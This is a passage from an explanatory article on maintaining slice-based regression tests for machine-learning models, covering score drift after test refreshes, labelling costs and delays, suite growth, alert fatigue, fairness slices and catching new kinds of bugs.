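The linked figure of 91.0% is only approximate. It is higher than the candidate's actual score on the old set, 90.3%, because the candidate improved more on the new examples than on the retired ones. If ten refreshes each added an error this large in the same direction, the line would end up nearly seven points too high. The team can check for this by occasionally running the latest model on the archived examples, if their labels are still correct.

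The team should not use the linked trend to decide whether performance on the slice is good enough. Suppose the team also requires a score of at least 88%. Both models fail that requirement on the new set, although the current model passed it on the old one. The team should not lower the minimum by 3.3 points to allow for the harder examples, because customers now send those examples and the model gets one in five of them wrong. The candidate is still the better model, so the team could release it and treat the low score as a fault to repair.

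### What the tests cost to maintain

For many teams, labelling takes the most work. With 50 slices and 100 new examples per slice every quarter, a team needs 20,000 labels a year. At five seconds each, that is about 28 hours of work. A physician may need ten minutes to label one patient, which would bring the total to more than 3,300 hours, or about two people working full time. Having two people label every example doubles the time, but it shows where they disagree, which three of Shankar and colleagues' interviewees had found labellers often did.

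One small company in the study hired freelancers to label only about 20 examples a day. At that rate, random sampling would take about 500 days to collect 300 examples of a slice with 3% of traffic, so a team that can label so few examples should choose a few slices and sample directly from them.

Some labels also arrive late. An engineer in finance said that feedback on live predictions was always at least two weeks late and sometimes never arrived. Another company spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand to avoid this delay.

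Test suites grow because adding a test after a failure is easy and nobody wants to be responsible for deleting one. A queue that produces one new slice a week adds 52 in a year. Every added test takes time to maintain and makes a good candidate model more likely to fail somewhere by chance. Teams can merge slices that always fail together. They can also let only the most important slices block a release and use the rest for diagnosis, but a regression on a diagnostic slice could then reach users.

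When too many alarms are false, people stop responding. An engineer working on recommendations told Shankar and colleagues that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Another interviewee's company was developing a model to filter alerts based on how engineers had responded to past ones. That would reduce the noise, but it could hide the first real failure of a kind that had previously produced only false alarms. These alerts came mostly from checks on live data, not slice tests, but engineers can also start ignoring a slice-test suite if too many of its failures are false. A test's owner should record how many of its failures were confirmed on fresh examples. A test that fails often but whose failures are never confirmed probably needs more examples.

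Some of the most important slices are hard to build because they depend on attributes the company doesn't record, such as users' race or disability. It may have good legal or privacy reasons for not recording them. Zhou suggests writing pairs of prompts that differ only in a stated age, gender or ethnicity and comparing the answers, which requires no information about real users. But this tests only how the model responds when someone mentions the attribute. The model can pass and still do worse on the way people in that group write or speak. To test that, the team needs examples from volunteers who disclose the attribute.

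A suite built only from past failures can also miss new bugs, because it catches them only if they damage the same behaviour as an earlier failure. Most of the bugs that Shankar and colleagues heard about had happened at only one company. For example, one engineer had forgotten to remove special characters from text, and another found that half the values in a data field had been missing for a long time. A manager working on self-driving cars described new training code in which someone had swapped two variables. Training accuracy was high, and the team found the mistake only because somebody happened to read the code.

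Teams therefore need slices from other sources too, such as the most common kinds of request and the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. Staff can also try to break the model themselves, as 11 of Cabrera and colleagues' 18 interviewees did. To find out which sources are worth the effort, a team could record where each slice came from and how many confirmed regressions it caught before release. It would also have to count the regressions that passed every test and reached users, because a suite that catches ten regressions a year is much less effective if it misses fifty than if it misses two.
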